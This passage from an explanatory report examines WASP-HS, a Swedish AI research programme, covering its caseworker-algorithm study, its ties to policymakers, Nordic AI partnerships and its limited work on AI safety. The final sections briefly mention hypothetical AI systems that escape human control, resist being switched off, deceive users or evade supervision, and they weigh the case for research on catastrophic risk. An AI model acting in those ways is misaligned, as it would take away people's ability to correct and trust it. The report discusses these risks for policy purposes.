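Lovisa Rambjer, a doctoral student in Skans's cluster, has studied AI's role in helping people back to work. Sweden's Public Employment Service has an algorithm that predicts how likely a jobseeker is to stay unemployed and uses that prediction to recommend who should join a labour market programme. Caseworkers can depart from the recommendation, and in *Prediction versus Discretion* Rambjer asks whether they should.

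There are good reasons to think caseworkers could help. The agency might want to give places to the people at highest risk of unemployment or to those a programme would help most. These groups can differ, because someone at very high risk may gain nothing from a particular programme. Even an algorithm that predicted unemployment perfectly could therefore assign places badly, and a caseworker who understood what each person needed could do better.

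Jobseekers in the study met caseworkers more or less at random, so differences in how the jobseekers fared should reflect the caseworkers' decisions. Rambjer reconstructed what would have happened if all caseworkers had followed the algorithm, and compared this with what they did. By departing from the algorithm's advice, caseworkers gave fewer places both to the people at highest risk and to those who would have benefited most.

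The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified. Caseworkers reduced this imbalance by sending more natives to programmes. Natives' employment then got worse, possibly because people in a programme have less time to look for work, and immigrants' employment did not change.

The paper is a working draft about one agency and one prediction tool. Caseworkers may also do things that employment figures don't measure, such as explaining a decision or noticing that someone is ill. Still, the result weakens the case for treating human oversight as a safeguard in itself, as many supporters of strict rules did in the EU consultation, because the power to overrule a system helps only when people can tell which of its decisions are wrong.

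### The wider range of projects

Labour economics is a small part of the programme's early research. Of the 28 projects the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation listed in 2019 and 2020, only Skans's has the labour market in its title. Five have ethics in their titles and four have law. Three are about business and management, and others deal with music and art, museum collections, political behaviour or medicine.

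The projects' methods differ as much as their subjects. Morten Fjeld's project on social drones uses "constructive design research", in which researchers learn partly by building things. Kristina Höök's project at KTH approaches the ethics of autonomous systems through bodily movement. Other economists can check an estimate like the 24-point effect by redoing the calculation, but people in the relevant field have to judge whether a design or a legal argument is persuasive. Counting papers or citations would therefore be a poor way to compare the projects.

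More results are likely from the early projects with five-year grants, such as Simon Lindgren's on artificial agents in online political debate and Barry Brown's on self-driving vehicles. Academic publishing adds to the delay, which is a particular problem with AI. Tallberg's group published in 2023 on opinions from 2020, and Hellsten and colleagues published in 2025 on grants from 2019 and 2020. The up-to-date registers that Skans now uses could shorten the delay for the clusters, at least in research on jobs.

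## What is its place in Nordic AI policy research and in AI safety?

WASP-HS researchers are in regular contact with Swedish and European policymakers, but there is little evidence that their work has changed national policy. The programme belongs to neither of the two new Nordic AI partnerships. In AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI, WASP-HS researchers study laws, institutions and users. They do very little work on how people could lose control of highly capable systems.

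### How the programme reaches policymakers

Slow publication matters less when researchers can talk to officials before their papers come out. WASP-HS researchers do this at the programme's Community Reference Meetings, where they offer to help Swedish public bodies and companies with questions about AI and look for chances to work with them. *The Participation Paradox in the Politics of AI* (Strange, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) reports on one such meeting on the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time.

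Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy organisation ALLAI, explained that the Act would ban a few uses of AI and set strict conditions for many others, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a public service. She warned that several exemptions then under discussion, including one for general-purpose AI, would create "major loopholes".

Two lawyers from Stockholm University, Liane Colonna and Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg, described how the Act could clash with older law. Under EU data protection rules, organisations must collect as little personal data as they can, but a system may need a lot of data to be as accurate and robust as the Act requires. They also noted that the proposal gave a large role to two private standards bodies, and that critics thought it neglected the people affected by AI systems.

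The discussion of public decisions was more practical. One suggestion was that if an agency's algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the state should compensate the person first and then claim the money back from whoever operates the system. The case is harder when the error favours the citizen, such as a subsidy paid to someone who does not qualify. The state might again have a claim against the operator, or it might have to bear the loss because it introduced the algorithm without allowing for that risk. Participants compared an official who relies on AI to a police officer who relies on an interpreter. The officer has to trust the interpretation but is still responsible for the decision.

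An agency's lawyers would find these questions useful, but the report reads more like notes from an academic seminar than advice to a government. Ten of its eleven authors work at universities, and it does not name the public bodies or companies that took part. The final Act contains rules for general-purpose models, which Muller would have welcomed, but they were much more likely prompted by the release of ChatGPT three months after the report than by the meeting in Sweden.

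The programme's yearly conference is aimed at a wider audience. Its 2021 theme was "Shaping a Future with AI – The Role of Policies", according to Umeå University's *WASP-HS Conference*. In 2023 the organisers invited policymakers and people from industry to join researchers in Malmö, according to MediaWell's announcement, though the invitation is not evidence of who came or what they learned.

The AI Welfare State cluster has closer ties to officials. Lönnqvist reports that its "Knowledge Exchange Partners", who are meant to stay involved throughout the project, include representatives of government agencies and the Swedish Internet Foundation. These contacts should help researchers get access to the agencies they study and pass on their findings. They could also make it harder to publish criticism of an agency whose goodwill the researchers still need.

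Some members of the programme have advised governments. Virginia Dignum, its first director, belonged to the EU expert group whose ethics guidelines, in Muller's account, laid the groundwork for the AI Act. That is probably the most influential post anyone in the programme has held. But the group published its guidelines in April 2019, two months before the foundations launched WASP-HS, so they were not a result of the programme.

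Dignum has continued this work at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab. In *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) advised the UN on how to set up its planned scientific panel on AI. Jason Tucker, who worked on both that submission and the 2022 report, spoke at a workshop on evidence-based policy with an expert from the European Commission's AI Office, according to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*. WASP-HS seems to fund at least some of the lab's work, since Lund University's catalogue lists a report by the lab and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, under a project that WASP-HS funds.

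### What the government has taken from it

The AI Commission, which the Swedish government appointed in December 2023, made 75 proposals for strengthening Swedish AI (AI-kommissionen, 2025). Its members included Fredrik Heintz, who leads the shared education programme WASP-ED. The commission wanted new graduate schools to train 600 PhDs with AI skills over ten years, at a cost of SEK 2.4 billion, and suggested WASP, WASP-HS and the life science centre SciLifeLab as models.

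The commission was therefore interested in how WASP-HS trains researchers. It relied on other sources for AI's likely effects on society, at least for the economic benefits. It cited an estimate consultants had made for Google that full use of generative AI would raise Sweden's yearly GDP by about 9 per cent within ten years.

The government partly adopted the idea of graduate schools, for which WASP-HS was one of three models. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) plans doctoral training in AI as part of new "excellence clusters". The accompanying *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* provides for at least SEK 100 million a year for AI within the programme that will fund the clusters. Neither document mentions WASP-HS. The clusters will probably be more technical and look much more like WASP, because the government wants companies and universities to use them to develop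 "groundbreaking and competitive solutions".

Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The government wants people to be able to understand and appeal decisions that officials make with the help of AI, and participants in the 2022 meeting wanted the same. But many lawyers and civil servants would reach that position without WASP-HS.

Researchers connected to the programme have been more visible as critics of the commission. Less than two weeks after the commission presented its roadmap, Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) objected in *The Swedish AI Commission’s Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero* that it had skipped the first question, roughly whether a task needs AI at all. (This is Simon Lindgren, not the programme's co-director Helena Lindgren.) The commission did write that AI is not the best solution to every problem, but it also called for public bodies to use AI on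 a much larger scale and offered little help in deciding where they should not.

Lund University made a more detailed case in its official response, *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). The contact person was Stefan Larsson, one of the leaders of The AI Welfare State. Lund argued that the commission saw technology as a subject for research, but saw laws, standards and ethics as things to draw up, without making clear what knowledge they should be based on. It also questioned the international index that the commission uses to track Sweden's progress. The United States ranks first on that index, but Lund found no evidence in the roadmap that this had made American public agencies better at their work.

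In its response, Lund cites WASP-HS as an example of the breadth that Swedish AI research needs, and asks the state to at least match the Wallenberg money as the foundations phase it out. Lund has an interest in making this argument because it would gain from such funding. KTH, a technical university with less to gain, also urged the government to include the humanities and social sciences.

The Swedish government has not promised to match WASP-HS's funding. Its action plan includes a Swedish Research Council programme on the social consequences of digitalisation, but that programme's file references date back to 2017, two years before WASP-HS began. The state was already funding research in this area, and there is no sign that it has expanded that research because of WASP-HS.

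### Outside the Nordic partnerships

Academic AI centres from the five Nordic countries formed a partnership called Nordic AIR on 26 February 2025, according to WASP's *National academic AI centers in the Nordics formalize collaboration*. The members are Sweden's WASP, Finland's Center for Artificial Intelligence, Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI, Norway's research consortium NORA and Iceland's CADIA. WASP-HS is not a member, and WASP's signature does not cover it because the two programmes are independent.

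The omission makes sense because the partnership focuses on foundational AI research. Pioneer Centre for AI's *Nordic AI Partnership* describes the members as institutions that produce "papers and code" in fields such as machine learning and computer vision, and few WASP-HS researchers do that kind of work.

More surprisingly, WASP-HS has no formal part in running New Nordics AI, a centre that opened in October 2025 and is meant to support AI policy in the region. The idea came from a Nordic expert group on ethical AI, the Nordic Council of Ministers backs the centre, and its coordinating office is to be in Stockholm. Global Relay lists its members as AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme from Denmark, TEK Norge from Norway and Almannarómur from Iceland, none of which is a university research programme. WASP-HS researchers could still advise the centre.

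Projects on similar subjects elsewhere in the region, such as Denmark's Algorithms, Data and Democracy project, also belong to neither partnership. The Nordic countries have set up joint bodies to build AI and promote its use, but seem to have no equivalent for studying its social effects. This is a missed opportunity, because the countries have similar welfare states but often introduce AI in different ways, so comparing them would be unusually informative. The best-known foreign partners of WASP-HS are American. It sends postdocs to Stanford, and the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation also mentions a collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

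### A larger programme for the same disciplines

Sweden will soon have a much larger programme alongside WASP-HS. On 19 November 2026 the Wallenberg foundations announced the Wallenberg Initiative for Social Sciences and Humanities (WISSH), with SEK 2.4 billion through 2039 (SEK 2.5 billion in the announcement's headline). The money will pay for a graduate school with 275 doctoral students, 100 postdocs, about 50 career-track positions and visiting professorships.

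If WISSH starts in 2027, it will have about SEK 185 million a year, three times the yearly average of WASP-HS. Doctoral training will take much of the money. At the AI Commission's rate of SEK 4 million per PhD, 275 students would cost SEK 1.1 billion, nearly half the programme's total budget.

WISSH covers the humanities and social sciences, so much of its research may have nothing to do with AI. But AI is one reason it exists. In the announcement, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation argues that the rapid rise of AI "in particular" shows the need for perspectives from outside technology and natural science. Peter Wallenberg Jr added that the humanities and social sciences had been "underfunded for many years".

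The announcement does not mention WASP-HS, and no other public statement was found on how the two programmes relate. The foundations plan to continue their existing grant programmes, so WASP-HS will probably run until 2031 as intended. After that, WISSH would be an obvious source of money for the same researchers, but they would no longer have funds reserved for AI and would have to compete with historians, linguists and others in these disciplines.

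Many WASP-HS doctoral students will want academic jobs before 2031. WISSH's fifty new career-track positions could keep some of them in Swedish research, even if only a few of those positions concern AI.

### The part of AI safety it covers

The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation divides the research in WASP-HS into five themes:

- Responsibility, ethics, regulation, and the implementation and use of AI
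- Democracy, political behaviour and international governance
- Communication, media and human-machine interaction
- Finance, work, organisation and management
- Knowledge, classification and learning

None of them mentions alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, or catastrophic risk, such as a system that escapes human control and kills large numbers of people. The titles of the foundation's six example projects, which include "Algorithms in the Workplace" and "AI Transparency and Consumer Trust", don't mention either topic. Christofer Edling, the programme's director, says the programme examines what becomes of people when technology can be autonomous and intelligent, but he seems to mean their role and purpose more than their survival.

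Some of the research is still relevant to catastrophic risk. Any plan to restrain dangerous AI would need rules that several countries accept, companies that comply and people who can spot a system's mistakes. Jonas Tallberg's group studies international rules, and a cluster called The Rule of AI studies compliance. The research also found that caseworkers at Sweden's employment agency did worse when they overruled an algorithm. If trained staff can't tell which predictions about jobseekers are wrong, supervising a far more capable system may be even harder.

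The clearest Wallenberg grant for research on very advanced AI appears to be outside WASP-HS. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Project Grants 2024* lists SEK 5 million to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm for "Cogito Machina: Investigating the Emergence of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The foundation lists the grant among its ordinary project awards and does not mention WASP-HS. How much of the project is about the dangers of AGI is not clear from the title.

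The same list includes a study of historical material in generative AI and another on whether pupils can trust robots that make things up. Both would have fitted easily into WASP-HS. The foundation evidently funds good proposals for AI research wherever they come from, so the fact that the AGI project sits outside the programme doesn't show that WASP-HS rejected the subject.

The state has not filled the gap either. The AI Commission proposed a Swedish AI safety institute with SEK 30 million a year and a separate research fund of SEK 50 million, but the government's 2026 action plan does not include the institute. The institute would have worked closely with KTH and a national centre for cybersecurity, and taken advice from the armed forces, the security services, universities and companies. The commission also wanted it to say so whenever its research showed that a supposed risk was imaginary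 or exaggerated.

### Present harms or catastrophic risk?

Swedish researchers disagree about how much attention catastrophic risk deserves. Dignum's work for the programme has focused on harms that already occur or soon could. The 2022 report she co-wrote covers biased data, people who have no say in how AI is built, and officials who cannot explain a decision. Lund University asks for a longer view in its response to the AI Commission, but its examples are workers who lose their skills, dependence on foreign digital infrastructure and changes in artistic work. These are gradual social changes that policymakers would have time to notice and respond to.

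Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, is one of the best-known Swedish academics on the other side. He has warned for years, including in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, that machines more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival. People who share this concern argue that society can correct a biased benefits system after it does damage, but would get no second chance after losing control of a system that could resist being switched off. If so, the research has to come first, even if loss of control is unlikely.

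AI-kommissionen's position was between the two but closer to the sceptics. It accepted that AGI might arrive within a few years and that concern about human survival "must be taken into account". It also regretted that parts of the public debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability", and insisted that work on safety be based on evidence. But it did not estimate the probability or cite a source for calling it very low. It presented its roadmap in November 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

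The demand for evidence is reasonable for most risks but works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can collect statistics on it. A strict rule would exclude such a catastrophe however likely it was. Indirect evidence is available, for instance from tests of whether current systems deceive their users or evade supervision. The sceptics are right that someone has to set a limit, because otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could claim money that would help people whom a welfare agency is treating unfairly today.

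The Government Offices of Sweden also write that concerns about "future existential risks" need to be taken seriously. They mention these risks in the same sentence as inappropriate use of AI and effects on work, then recommend guidance for individuals and information about existing rules, which may reassure people but would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

WASP-HS could do more on AI safety without abandoning its present work. SEK 6 million, the size of most of its early grants and less than 1 per cent of its budget, would pay for a study of what Swedish authorities could do if a widely used AI system began to evade human control. The study would fit well within The Rule of AI.
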